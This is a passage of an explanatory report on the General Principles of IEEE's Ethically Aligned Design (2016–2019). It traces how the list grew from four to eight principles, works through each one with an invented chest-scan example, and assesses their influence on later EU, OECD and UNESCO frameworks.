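# The General Principles of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019, and Their Influence

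## How the document was written and how its list of principles grew

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a guidance document on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), its term for what most people call AI and robotics. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional organisation, published it as a draft for public comment in December 2016 (Version 1), a second draft in December 2017 (Version 2) and a First Edition in 2019. The General Principles chapter lists ethical requirements that apply to all A/IS, from care robots to chatbots. The list had four entries in Version 1, five in Version 2 and eight in the First Edition.

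### The people who wrote it

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a largely volunteer program of the IEEE Standards Association, wrote all three editions. IEEE dates the Initiative's launch to April 2016, though the First Edition traces the work back to 2015. At the time of the First Edition, the roboticist Raja Chatila chaired the Initiative, Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair and John C. Havens was executive director. The members worked in committees, roughly one per chapter.

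The First Edition names Alan Winfield, a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, as founding chair of the General Principles committee. By 2019 the co-chairs were Mark Halverson and Peet van Biljon, who each ran their own company. The 2016 record, however, lists Winfield and Firth-Butterfield as joint chairs and Halverson as an ordinary member.

The rest of the committee also changed a good deal. Version 1 lists 16 people and the First Edition lists 22, but only seven names appear on both lists. About two thirds of the people behind the eight principles were therefore not on the committee that drafted the original four. These new members are one obvious possible source of the added principles.

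### What kind of document it is

*Ethically Aligned Design* came out of Industry Connections, an IEEE Standards Association program in which groups develop ideas about an emerging technology, sometimes as a first step towards a standard. Their output is not binding. Version 1 (2016) has a legal notice stating that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and is provided "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS".

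IEEE called Version 1 a "working reference tool". According to its other disclaimers, it is not a code of conduct or a professional code of ethics, since engineers already have those, nor is it a position, a policy statement or a formal report. Being listed as a committee member did not mean that a person agreed with the committee's chapter, because members "may not have achieved final consensus" on the content.

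Version 2 had a similar disclaimer, which said that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and not the views of IEEE. The First Edition has somewhat higher standing. Its opinions still belong to its authors, but the Board of Governors of the Standards Association passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" it to businesses, governments and the public for their consideration. The resolution endorses the document as guidance and does not make the principles requirements, even though most of them use "shall", which in an actual IEEE standard marks something mandatory.

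### Two drafts and a First Edition

IEEE released Version 1 on 13 December 2016 as a request for input. Over 100 experts had contributed to its eight chapters, which contained more than 80 issues and proposals. The public had until 6 March 2017 to respond and sent in over 200 pages of comments. Version 2 followed in December 2017. By then the Initiative had more than 250 members, and the document had five new chapters and over 120 issues and proposals. A second request for input brought in more than 300 pages.

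Later headcounts are harder to interpret. The Board's resolution credits "more than a thousand experts" with developing the First Edition. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition* puts the open community around the Initiative at over 2,000. These figures seem to cover anyone who took part in the wider effort. For the General Principles chapter itself, 22 contributors is the more useful number.

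Both drafts made "candidate recommendations". Committees were still debating the options, and IEEE chose the label "so as not to imply these are final recommendations at this time". IEEE's *Executive Summary* of Version 2 sets out the plan for the last step. A new organising committee would set criteria, and the committees would then vote on each candidate under the Standards Association's consensus rules. IEEE also expected to arrange the final text by theme instead of by committee.

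The First Edition uses the plain term "recommendations", but its account of how they gained that status is vaguer than the plan. IEEE wrote that "a vetting process has taken place within the global community", but gave no vote counts or list of rejected proposals. Reviewers considered whether the chapters were consistent with each other, how mature each one was, and whether the content fitted IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. The committee-based chapters were kept, except for three that were not ready in time: autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

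So the change of label is evidence that some internal review happened. It says little about how much support any single principle had.

### The three lists

The table matches the principles by subject. The numbers give their order in each edition.

| Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human benefit | 1. Human rights | 1. Human rights |
| – | 2. Well-being | 2. Well-being |
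| – | – | 3. Data agency |
| – | – | 4. Effectiveness |
| 3. Transparency | 4. Transparency | 5. Transparency |
| 2. Responsibility | 3. Accountability | 6. Accountability |
| 4. Education and awareness | 5. Awareness of misuse | 7. Awareness of misuse |
| – | – | 8. Competence |

No principles were removed from the list between 2016 and 2019, and two of the three renamings look cosmetic. "Human benefit" was already about human rights in 2016, and the executive summary of Version 1 already called it "Human Rights". Under "responsibility", Version 1 recommended a register of key facts about each system, such as its intended use and reward function. The 2019 text under "accountability" includes a register with nearly the same items.

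The fourth principle changed more. In 2016 its proposals were all about educating the public and the police. By 2019 its first recommendation was that designers and manufacturers should build systems to minimise opportunities for misuse.

The form of the principles also changed. Version 1 framed each one with a question, such as "How can we ensure that AI/AS are transparent?" (AI/AS, the earlier abbreviation, stood for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.) The First Edition instead states what people must do.

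### Where the four additions came from

Well-being is the easiest addition to trace. It was in the document's subtitle from the start, and the opening pages of Version 1 proposed human well-being as the "metric for progress in the algorithmic age", but none of the four original principles mentioned it. Version 2 added a chapter on well-being metrics and a well-being principle, which brought the list into line with the document's stated purpose. The Well-being committee later inspired a standards project on the subject.

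Data agency took longer to become a principle and was added only in 2019. Version 1 already had a chapter on personal data, whose committee argued that people should be able to define, access and manage their own data. Version 2's summary called control over access to one's data a "fundamental need", but listed it among the document's objectives rather than in the General Principles. By 2019 the committee had changed its name from "Individual Access Control" to "Individual Agency", and the new principle also uses the word "agency". The principle's reading list includes a standards project, inspired by the committee, for a software agent that manages a person's data. The committee almost certainly influenced the principle, although IEEE does not say so explicitly.

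Effectiveness and competence had no committee of their own, and it is plausible that they came from the lawyers. Under legal accountability, Version 2's summary gave two examples of frameworks to consider: property law, and limits on which decisions people may delegate to machines. The First Edition's summary has more under that heading, including a call for standards of "transparency, competence, accountability, and evidence of effectiveness". Those are four of the eight General Principles, and the last phrase is close to the effectiveness principle, under which creators and operators should "provide evidence of the effectiveness" of their systems.

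Nicolas Economou, who co-chaired the Law committee with John Casey, also sat on the General Principles committee in 2019. So did Bruce Hedin, principal scientist at H5, where Economou was chief executive. Neither was listed as a member in 2016.

This is still an inference. People who sit on two committees can carry ideas in either direction, and IEEE does not name a proposer for either principle. The reading list under competence includes a law review article and a paper on fault in autonomous systems, which fits a legal origin. The list under effectiveness contains only work on robotics and computing benchmarks, including a book co-edited by Raj Madhavan, who was on the Initiative's executive committee and had earlier founded an IEEE technical committee on measuring the performance of robots. The legal route therefore looks fairly likely for competence. For effectiveness, robotics benchmarking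 is a serious alternative, and both sources may have contributed.

### What the public comments asked for

Version 1 could be criticized as a "Western" document. IEEE partly acknowledged this in the front matter, writing that "most of us come from North America and Europe", and the only ethical tradition in the opening statement was Aristotle's. IEEE responded partly by recruiting new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil for Version 2, whose introduction included Shinto, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics alongside Aristotle and Kant. Sara Mattingly-Jordan, a member of the Initiative, also wrote a separate report, *Becoming a Leader in Global Ethics*, to expand on what the first round of comments had suggested.

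The broadening mostly affected the membership and the Classical Ethics chapter, and changed the principles little. The human rights principle rests on much the same United Nations treaties in 2019 as in 2016. Its recommendation on translating legal duties into technical ones gained a sentence saying that the method should allow for "diverse cultural norms". Under accountability, Version 1 told designers to take cultural differences into account "when relevant", and the First Edition removed those two words.

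IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the second-round submissions as they arrived and lists about seventy entries in its contents. Sixteen are from groups at the University of Virginia, mostly engineering students, so the document's 300 pages are a weaker sign of professional interest than they might seem. Better-known respondents included the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the chipmaker Intel, and Martin Peterson of Texas A&M University.

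The case of ARTICLE 19 shows why it is hard to trace changes in the document to particular comments. Niels ten Oever, the organisation's head of digital, had been on the General Principles committee since 2016, and a colleague, Vidushi Marda, was on it by 2019. ARTICLE 19 could therefore influence the drafting whether or not anyone acted on its written submission. The final chapter thanks the committee's members and does not attribute any change to a particular respondent.

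Some of the shorter submissions make specific requests that can be set against the 2019 text. Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, wrote in January 2018 with 18 numbered points, and the results were mixed:

- Vlad complained that the page on misuse barely mentioned safety, which covers unintentional misuse. The 2019 text on misuse opens with the risk of "deliberate or accidental misuse".
- Vlad wanted a general rule that users can override a system in exceptional circumstances. The new competence principle tells creators to let operators override a system "in appropriate circumstances".
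- Vlad doubted that people could ever make sense of some advanced systems, and saw this as a trade-off between risk and benefit. The First Edition grants that some tasks "may defy simple explanation", but the principle still says the basis of a decision should "always be discoverable".
- Vlad also wanted engineers to build ethically neutral systems, as a knife is neutral, and pass the ethical responsibility to the user. The First Edition went the other way and put duties on creators in most of its principles.

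The first two are close matches, but neither idea is unusual, and a safety-minded committee could have reached both independently. The override rule in particular would follow from any principle about competent operators.

Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, distrusted self-regulation and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. None of the eight principles requires such a check, but the effectiveness recommendations say that safety certifiers and regulators should be able to get a system's test results easily. A note in another chapter also calls for certification by qualified agencies with public authorities involved. Karen Rivoire, who had spent 27 years in marketing and human resources, suggested adding simple questions to the principles, including "what will we not do?". She thought that one page of questions would change behaviour more than a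 full report. IEEE instead replaced its questions with imperatives.

### Where the document stands now

The First Edition was still the current text in late 2026, although IEEE had written in 2019 that it expected future editions. The initiative's successor, the Global Initiative 2.0, says it will build on the existing work and is planning a separate report on AI governance, but does not mention a second edition. A companion series, which began with *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, offers companies advice on staffing and culture.

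## What each of the eight principles requires

Each principle in the First Edition has a one-sentence duty, some background, one or more recommendations and a reading list. The duty and the recommendations sometimes differ in what they require or whom they apply to. IEEE calls those who design and manufacture a system its "creators" and those with expertise specific to its use its "operators".

| Principle | Who the duty names | Who the recommendations address |
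|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights | Nobody | Society, standards bodies, regulators |
| 2. Well-being | Creators | Nobody ("A/IS should prioritize…") |
| 3. Data agency | Creators | Organisations, including governments |
| 4. Effectiveness | Creators and operators | Creators, operators, industry bodies |
| 5. Transparency | Nobody | Writers of standards |
| 6. Accountability | Nobody | Legislatures, courts, creators, operators |
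| 7. Awareness of misuse | Creators | Creators, public educators |
| 8. Competence | Creators and operators | Creators, operators, organisations that run A/IS |

The principles mostly did not name who must act until 2019. IEEE's summary of Version 2 had already turned Version 1's questions into commands, such as "Minimize the risks of their misuse", but did not specify who should carry them out.

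Seven of the eight duties use "shall", the mandatory word in IEEE standards, while most of the recommendations use "should". IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual* uses "should" for a course that is preferred but not necessarily required. The manual does not govern *Ethically Aligned Design*, but it is sensible to read the chapter in a similar way, treating each duty as a goal and the recommendations as suggested ways to work towards it. This reading makes several of the problems below less serious.

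This section uses an invented example, with invented numbers, to show what the principles would mean in practice. A company makes software that reads chest scans and flags suspected lung cancer, and a hospital buys it for its radiologists. The company is the creator and the radiologists are the operators.

### 1. Human rights

The First Edition requires people to create and operate A/IS so that the systems "respect, promote, and protect internationally recognized human rights". In both drafts, the principle was only that systems should not infringe those rights. The 2019 duty is wider because a company can avoid infringing a right by doing nothing, but must act to promote it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are on the reading list, give states the duty to protect rights and companies the responsibility to respect them. The First Edition does not divide the duties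 this way.

There are four recommendations:

- Standards and regulators should oversee the use of A/IS.
- Someone should develop a way to turn legal obligations into technical requirements.
- A/IS should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control".
- A/IS should not have rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future".

In 2017, IEEE added a requirement, absent from Version 1, that systems be subordinate to human control. Other requirements became weaker. IEEE wrote in 2016 that systems "must be verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and that people must always be able to trace the root cause of any harm. The 2019 text still calls on society to assure safety and security, but no longer mentions verification or the system's whole lifetime. It makes governance frameworks responsible for ensuring traceability.

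A company that makes a system for reading medical scans would consider patients' privacy and dignity in its risk assessment. The chapter requires little more than this, because IEEE concedes that coding human rights directly into a system "may be difficult or impossible". Human control would mean that a radiologist makes the final diagnosis. The requirement that people always have control is harder to apply to a car's emergency brake, which has to act before a person could approve it. The brake can meet the requirement if "control" means that people decide where to use a system and can switch it off.

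### 2. Well-being

Creators must adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion". Ethically Aligned Design argues that a system can be legal, profitable and safe and still harm people's mental health, their autonomy or their ability to achieve their goals. Its only recommendation under this principle is to prioritise well-being in all designs, using the best available and widely accepted metrics. The company would therefore measure more than sales and correct readings. It might also measure how anxious patients are while they wait for a result, or how well they live after treatment.

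Version 2 warned against optimising well-being scores, but the First Edition dropped the warning. This seems a loss, since a score is only a proxy for well-being. If the company tuned its software to make patients report feeling calm, the software could raise those scores by playing down alarming findings.

The 2019 wording offers some protection against this. The Version 2 summary told people to "prioritize metrics of well-being", whereas the new duty is about well-being itself. The 2019 wording also makes well-being "a" primary criterion, not the only one, so software that comforted patients by misleading them would still fail the effectiveness principle.

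### 3. Data agency

Creators must give people the ability to "access and securely share their data", so that people keep control over their identity. *Ethically Aligned Design* argues in its background section that digital consent does not work, because most people click through long, unreadable terms to get the service they want. IEEE therefore says that complying with existing models of consent is not enough.

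As a remedy, IEEE proposes a personal data agent, which is software that an individual owns and fully controls. Other parties would send it requests to use the person's data, and it would issue "limited and specific authorizations" case by case. For example, a patient's agent could let a hospital use a scan for diagnosis but not let a company train a model on it. For children and people who cannot make informed decisions, IEEE asks only that someone check whether current guardianship arrangements are suitable.

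The duty mentions access and sharing, but the recommendation is largely about the power to refuse. The duty also falls on creators, who cannot meet it alone because an agent works only where the data is in a "compatible system". This is presumably why the recommendation is addressed to organisations in general and calls for them to start "immediately", a word that appears in no other recommendation in the chapter. The duty can fairly be read as requiring creators to build systems that can receive and follow an agent's instructions.

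### 4. Effectiveness

Creators and operators must provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. The seven recommendations are the most technical in the chapter:

1. Creators should define valid and meaningful metrics, and make the results easy to obtain for users, safety certifiers and regulators.
2. Creators should explain how to interpret the results and respond to them.
3. Operators should follow this guidance as far as their circumstances warrant.
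4. Measurements based on a sample should account for sampling error, for example with a confidence interval.
5. Creators should design systems so that people can combine results from many deployments, such as a whole fleet of driverless cars.
6. People interpreting the results should allow for differences in aims and circumstances between deployments.
7. Industry bodies should work towards standards for measuring and reporting effectiveness.

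Suppose the company tests its software on 200 past scans with known outcomes, and the software gets 180 right. The success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93% (using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). A hospital that needs at least 88% accuracy should not treat this test as proof that the software will meet that requirement.

The choice of metric also matters. If only 20 of the 200 patients had cancer, software that called everyone healthy would also get 180 right. The company should therefore report how many cancers the software missed and how many healthy patients it flagged. If all the scans came from adults at one large hospital, the results would be weak evidence of how well the software works for children, or at a clinic with older scanners.

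IEEE does not say how effective a system has to be. That is reasonable, since no single threshold would suit both a cancer detector and a chatbot. The first recommendation does refer to a system's objectives and "risk tolerances".

The Law chapter of the First Edition defines effectiveness more broadly. It compares A/IS to a herbicide, which has to kill weeds without harming other plants, the person using it or the environment. Under that definition, an evaluation may also have to cover privacy and bias. This matters because none of the eight principles is specifically about fairness.

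### 5. Transparency

The basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". This is the only duty that uses "should". IEEE does not explain this weaker wording, and the word "always" suggests a strict requirement.

The level of transparency varies by audience, and IEEE lists five:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why.
- Creators, including those who validate and certify the system, need to know its processes and input data.
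- Accident investigators need to know what happened inside the system.
- People in the legal process need evidence.
- The public needs grounds for confidence in the technology.

The 2016 edition described the second audience simply as those who validate and certify a system, but the 2019 edition treated them as a kind of creator. This conflicts with the chapter's definition of creators as designers and manufacturers. It also makes it harder to distinguish a company from the people who check its work, although IEEE may only have meant that both groups need the same technical detail.

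The only recommendation is to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It comes with three examples: a home robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that" button, certifiers could see the algorithms and how the creators verified them, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box could store data for investigators. In the hospital, a radiologist might press a button to see which part of a scan led to a warning. If the software missed a tumour, an investigator would need the stored image, the software version and the score it produced.

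The principle uses "discoverable", a weaker word than "explained". It requires that someone with the right access could find out why the software reached a result, not that every patient understand the software. A later section discusses whether this is possible for modern systems.

### 6. Accountability

This is the principle where the duty and the recommendations are furthest apart. People must create and operate A/IS "to provide an unambiguous rationale" for decisions, which sounds like a stricter version of transparency. But the four recommendations are mostly about people and the law:

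- Legislatures and courts should clarify who is responsible and liable, if possible before anyone develops or deploys a system. In 2016 they were to do so "during development and deployment".
- Designers and developers should take account of the cultural norms of their users.
- Companies, governments, insurers, lawyers, users and others should work together on norms where none exist.
- Registration and record-keeping should make it "always possible to find out who is legally responsible".

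Creators and operators should register the following about each system:

- its intended use
- its training data and training environment, if applicable
- its sensors and real-world data sources
- its algorithms
- its process graphs
- its model features
- its user interfaces
- its actuators and outputs
- its optimisation goals, loss functions and reward functions (the measures that it learns to improve)

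For the scan reader, this register would show what the company designed the software to detect and the data used to train it, but not the reasons for any particular diagnosis.

The earlier editions help explain the mismatch. The Version 2 summary asked people to ensure that a system's "designers and operators are responsible and accountable", which fits the recommendations well. The 2019 edition replaced this with a demand for a rationale but left the recommendations much the same. Version 1 had a similar demand in its background section, which required manufacturers to be able to prove "why a system operates in certain ways". The 2019 background is supposed to support the duty, but it says only that manufacturers "must be accountable" and no longer mentions giving reasons.

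The First Edition also has two versions of the duty. The executive summary and the list at the start of the chapter require a rationale "for all decisions made", but the heading of the principle leaves out "all". The company would need a rationale for every scan under the first version, while a general account of how the software classifies scans might be enough under the second.

The term "unambiguous" is difficult too. An expert might trace a warning to one region of a scan and still not know whether the software reacted to a tumour or an old scar. The rationale would then be ambiguous even though the basis of the decision was at least partly discoverable.

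The most charitable reading of the accountability principle draws on the Law chapter, where accountability means keeping "clear and transparent lines of responsibility" and being open to inquiries. The required rationale would then be whatever record investigators need to work out who was at fault. This reading makes the principle coherent, although few people would guess it from the duty alone.

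### 7. Awareness of misuse

Creators must guard against "all potential misuses and risks of A/IS in operation". The 2019 edition adds that they should learn how people might misuse a system and design it to "minimize the opportunity" for misuse. After this, it keeps the older recommendations on public education, which include ethics and security education, credible experts who can calm unwarranted fears, and workshops run by the police.

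The change moves much of the burden from the public to the companies, which are usually better placed to act. But where Version 1 gave the example of "unscrupulous manufacturers" exploiting vulnerable users, the 2019 edition refers to "unscrupulous parties", which covers more people but no longer singles out manufacturers.

Nobody can guard against every potential misuse, because nobody can list them all. The company might foresee that hackers could alter scans, that an insurer might want the results, or that a busy clinic might use the software on children even though the company tested it only on adults. It could respond with secure image files, access controls and an age check.

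In a style manual, IEEE (2014) advised standards writers against this kind of wording. It told them to avoid guarantees where unforeseen circumstances might change the outcome, and suggested "minimize", the word used in the recommendation, as one substitute. A later manual from IEEE (2021) was stricter, listing "minimize" itself as a word to check and offering "reduce" as an alternative. Neither manual applied to *Ethically Aligned Design*, but they support reading the duty in the light of its recommendation. "Guard against" also need not mean "prevent", since someone can guard against a thing properly and still fail to stop it.

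### 8. Competence

Creators must specify the knowledge and skill that safe and effective operation requires, and operators must adhere to this. The concern is that, as algorithmic decisions become normal, operators become less likely to question them and perhaps less able to. There are five recommendations:

- Creators should specify the knowledge that operators need, both for the whole system and for its components.
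- Creators should build in safeguards against incompetent operation. The examples are warnings, fewer functions for novices, and shutting the system down in potentially risky conditions.
- Creators should tell the people affected what the operator does, what skills this takes and what operator error could lead to.
- Organisations that run A/IS should have written policies on who may operate a system, what training they need, how to measure its performance and when to override it.
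- Operators should make sure, before they start, that they have access to the necessary expertise. They need not have all of it themselves.

In the hospital, a trainee might be able to view the warnings but not change the threshold that triggers them. The radiologist would need to be able to consult a statistician, but would not have to be one. The written policy would specify when to disregard the software, such as when a scan is blurred.

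Shutting a system down can be unsafe. Commenting on "fail-safe" design in feedback that IEEE collected, Emil Vlad noted that some systems, such as an aircraft's flight management system, cause accidents when they stop. If the hospital relied on the scan reader overnight, a sudden shutdown could delay urgent diagnoses. IEEE offers shutdown only as one example of a safeguard, so the company could choose a reduced mode instead.

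Defining operators as people with expertise in using a system causes a smaller problem, because it makes "incompetent operator" almost a contradiction in terms. The principle makes more sense if "operator" means whoever actually uses the system for its work.

### When the principles conflict

The chapter has no rule for cases where two principles conflict, and such cases would soon arise with the scan reader. If many patients refused to share their scans, the company would have less evidence of the software's effectiveness, and the remaining patients might not be typical. A simpler model might be easier to explain but miss more cancers. A public register of the software's features would help both investigators and anyone who wanted to fool the software.

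This is a common problem with lists of principles. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) argues that short descriptions of principles cannot remove all the conflicts between them, and that developers may settle the same conflict in different ways. One team might choose the option with the best overall consequences, while another might use maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible. Both teams could say they had followed all eight principles, even if the first chose the scan reader with the highest average accuracy and the second chose the one with the highest accuracy for its worst-served group of patients.

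The First Edition gives some guidance on priorities. Its General Principles chapter opens by putting benefits to people and the environment above "commercial and other considerations", so the company could not choose a worse model because it was cheaper. The same page includes the phrase "human beneficence within human rights", which may mean that rights limit what anyone can do in the name of well-being, though IEEE does not explain it.

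The Law chapter covers effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency in legal systems, and tells policymakers and practitioners to find the right balance for the circumstances. According to the chapter, where there is a well-established measure of effectiveness, the other three may add to trust without being necessary for it. By that logic, a hospital could accept a fairly opaque system for reading scans if it had an excellent record.

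Leaving the balance between principles open is defensible for a list that has to cover every kind of A/IS. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* also points out that principles give developers a common vocabulary and a starting point for discussion. But the General Principles chapter does not recommend that creators record which principle they put first and why, though it could have.

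## Which later frameworks took up the principles

IEEE was already claiming influence for its document in endnotes to the First Edition. In one, it wrote that draft guidelines from a European Commission expert group cite the document "as a major source of their inspiration", and claimed that the document had been "guiding policy creation" at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In another, it gave a guide from IBM as an example of the document's effect on industry.

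Four kinds of evidence could support claims like these. From strongest to weakest, they are:

- A later text credits the document. This proves that the writers knew of it, but not that they would have written anything different without it.
- Distinctive wording matches. An unusual shared phrase is good evidence of a link, although both texts may have copied it from a third.
- The same people worked on both texts. This shows that ideas had an easy way to travel, not that they did.
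- The themes are similar. This is very weak evidence when most documents in the field share the same themes.

### The European draft

In 2018 the European Commission appointed the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write non-binding ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December and the final text in April 2019. IEEE's claim about the draft is an exaggeration. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) mentions *Ethically Aligned Design* once, in a footnote listing six documents that another project, AI4People, had surveyed. The group credited its five principles to AI4People.

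The footnote is still the strongest kind of evidence, but only for the narrower claim that the group knew Version 2 was one of AI4People's sources.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group's first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. Her examples of earlier non-governmental work are the Asilomar Principles, the Partnership on AI, the Montreal Declaration and AI4People. She did not mean the list to be complete, so IEEE's absence proves little, but she would probably have mentioned IEEE if it had been a major source.

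The draft's wording provides little evidence of IEEE's influence either. The AI HLEG wanted people to be able to understand systems "at varying levels of comprehension and expertise", which resembles IEEE's view that different audiences need different kinds of transparency. It also complained, as IEEE did in its data agency principle, that online "consumers give consent without consideration". Neither phrase is unusual enough to suggest copying.

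The draft may also have had some influence on the First Edition, which came out later and cites the draft in a note on systems that people can trust.

### AI4People as an indirect route

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) wanted to combine existing lists of principles instead of writing another one. Their six source documents contained 47 principles, five of them from Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

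They sorted the 47 under the four standard principles of bioethics, which are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They then added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. IEEE's principles ended up in three of the five groups:

| AI4People principle | What it cites from IEEE's Version 2 |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | Well-being |
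| Non-maleficence | Avoiding misuse; privacy, as part of human rights |
| Autonomy | Nothing |
| Justice | Nothing |
| Explicability | Transparency and accountability |

Explicability is the principle that IEEE most likely contributed to. This new principle combines "transparency" and "accountability", and IEEE's document is the only one of the six sources that Floridi and colleagues cite for both. But they found some version of the idea in all six, so they might well have reached it without IEEE.

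Data agency, effectiveness and competence, all added in 2019, could not have taken this route.

The overlap in people is much more striking. Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi all co-wrote the AI4People paper and served on the AI HLEG. They also held senior positions in IEEE's initiative, Chatila as chair and the other two on the executive committee. The AI HLEG's member list gives the initiative as one of Chatila's affiliations. Luciano Floridi, who chaired AI4People's scientific committee, was also a member of the AI HLEG.

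The group adopted its guidelines by consensus, so three of its 52 members could not have imposed IEEE's list on the others. They could still have suggested ideas in meetings without the source being cited. Some unrecorded influence is therefore quite likely, although nobody can say which ideas it involved.

### What survived in the final guidelines

The AI HLEG revised the draft considerably after receiving comments from more than 500 people and organisations. The final text has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence, the principle under which AI4People had placed IEEE's idea of well-being. Smuha names beneficence as one of the group's most controversial topics. Well-being remains as part of one of the seven requirements that the group derived from the principles.

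The final guidelines do credit IEEE directly in one place. The draft gave ISO standards, the Fair Trade mark and "Made in Europe" as examples of standards and labels. The final version names the IEEE P7000 series alongside ISO standards. This credits IEEE's standards projects, not the General Principles, but both came out of the same initiative.

Version 2 also has a weak, indirect link to European law. The recitals of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which explain the law's purpose, mention the seven requirements. But Version 2 was only one of AI4People's six sources, and AI4People was only one of the influences on the AI HLEG, so it would be an overstatement to say that the AI Act is based on *Ethically Aligned Design*.

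### The OECD, UNESCO and IBM

IEEE cited no document or passage for its claim about the United Nations and the OECD. The First Edition came out in March 2019, two months before the OECD's member countries adopted their AI Principles, so IEEE must have been describing work in progress at the OECD. It also cannot have meant the finished *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021.

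The OECD's preamble refers only in general terms to work on AI by other governmental and non-governmental bodies, which could include IEEE or any of dozens of others.

Some details of the OECD and UNESCO texts are similar to IEEE's. In its 2024 revision, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. IEEE had already asked creators, under its competence principle, to let operators override a system. UNESCO opposes legal personality for AI systems, and IEEE opposed giving them rights equal to human rights.

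Both similarities have other plausible explanations. Engineers fitted machines with emergency stops long before anyone wrote AI principles. In 2017, the European Parliament started a wide public argument by suggesting that some robots might become "electronic persons".

IEEE also named IBM's guide, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, as an example of influence without saying what IBM had taken. The guide predates the First Edition, so only the drafts could have shaped it. IEEE later quoted the guide in *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, but that doesn't show that IBM drew on IEEE's work. Better evidence is that Rossi worked at IBM while serving on the initiative's executive committee, which makes contact between IBM and the initiative very likely and borrowing possible.

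### The lists side by side

The table compares the eight principles with the AI HLEG's final requirements and the principles of the OECD and UNESCO. The last two rows cover subjects that have no principle of their own in IEEE's list.

| First Edition | AI HLEG (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights | Basis of the whole text | Own principle, with democratic values | One of four founding values |
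| 2. Well-being | Own requirement, with the environment | Own principle, with inclusive growth | Partly, under sustainability |
| 3. Data agency | Privacy and data governance | Privacy, under human rights | Privacy and data protection |
| 4. Effectiveness | Accuracy and reliability, under robustness | Partly, under robustness | Partly, under proportionality |
| 5. Transparency | Own requirement | Own principle | Own principle |
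| 6. Accountability | Own requirement | Own principle | Own principle |
| 7. Awareness of misuse | Partly, under robustness and safety | Partly, under robustness | Partly, under safety and security |
| 8. Competence | No separate requirement | No separate principle | Partly, under awareness and literacy |
| Fairness (none) | Own requirement | Part of the human rights principle | Own principle |
| Human control (under 1) | Own requirement | Part of the human rights principle | Own principle |

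Human rights, transparency and accountability are prominent in all four texts, so they are poor evidence of borrowing from IEEE. The more distinctive parts of IEEE's list would be better evidence, but later frameworks mostly did not adopt them.

Data agency looks common only if it means privacy. None of the other three lists includes anything like IEEE's personal data agent.

Well-being is also a common general aim, but IEEE went further and made it a criterion of success. The closest match is the European draft, in which the AI HLEG wanted the user's well-being, "as explicitly defined by the user", to be central to how a system functions. That would let users decide what well-being means, whereas IEEE relied on established metrics.

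Competence appears as a principle in later frameworks less often than any of the other seven. The European draft has a checklist question about whether people have the skills to take on responsibility. UNESCO's principle on literacy is mainly about educating the public, and in that respect it is closer to IEEE's 2016 principle on education and awareness than to the 2019 principle on competence.

The idea behind the competence principle did better in legislation. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to what IEEE wanted, but similar rules are common for dangerous equipment, so it is not strong evidence that lawmakers took the idea from IEEE.

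### The missing fairness principle

Fairness is the most obvious gap in IEEE's list. The gap is easy to see in AI4People's discussion of justice, which quotes every one of the paper's sources except Version 2 of Ethically Aligned Design. IEEE did not add fairness to the list in 2019.

IEEE's defenders can reply that fairness is part of human rights. The background to Principle 1 cites the UN conventions on discrimination against women and on the rights of persons with disabilities, and the reading list includes the convention on racial discrimination. IEEE also defined "ethical" in its executive summary to include "social fairness", and other chapters discuss bias. In the chapter on research methods, for example, IEEE warns that systems contain "values and biases" that can affect voting, policing and banking.

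This reply shows that IEEE did not overlook discrimination. It is less convincing as a defence of the list, because the treaties are addressed to states and do not specify what a company should test. The chest-scan software could miss twice as many tumours in women as in men, and none of the eight principles explicitly requires its maker to report results separately for the two groups.

The European draft was much more specific. The AI HLEG asked in its checklist which definition of fairness applies to a system, how the developers measure it, and whether they keep testing for bias while the system is in use. IEEE could have included similar questions under effectiveness without adding a ninth principle.

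The omission matters most for people who read only the list, which is the part of the 290-page document they are most likely to read. The full document contains a fair amount about bias.

### What the content analyses count

Several researchers have coded large numbers of AI ethics documents by theme and counted the results. Four of these content analyses are well known:

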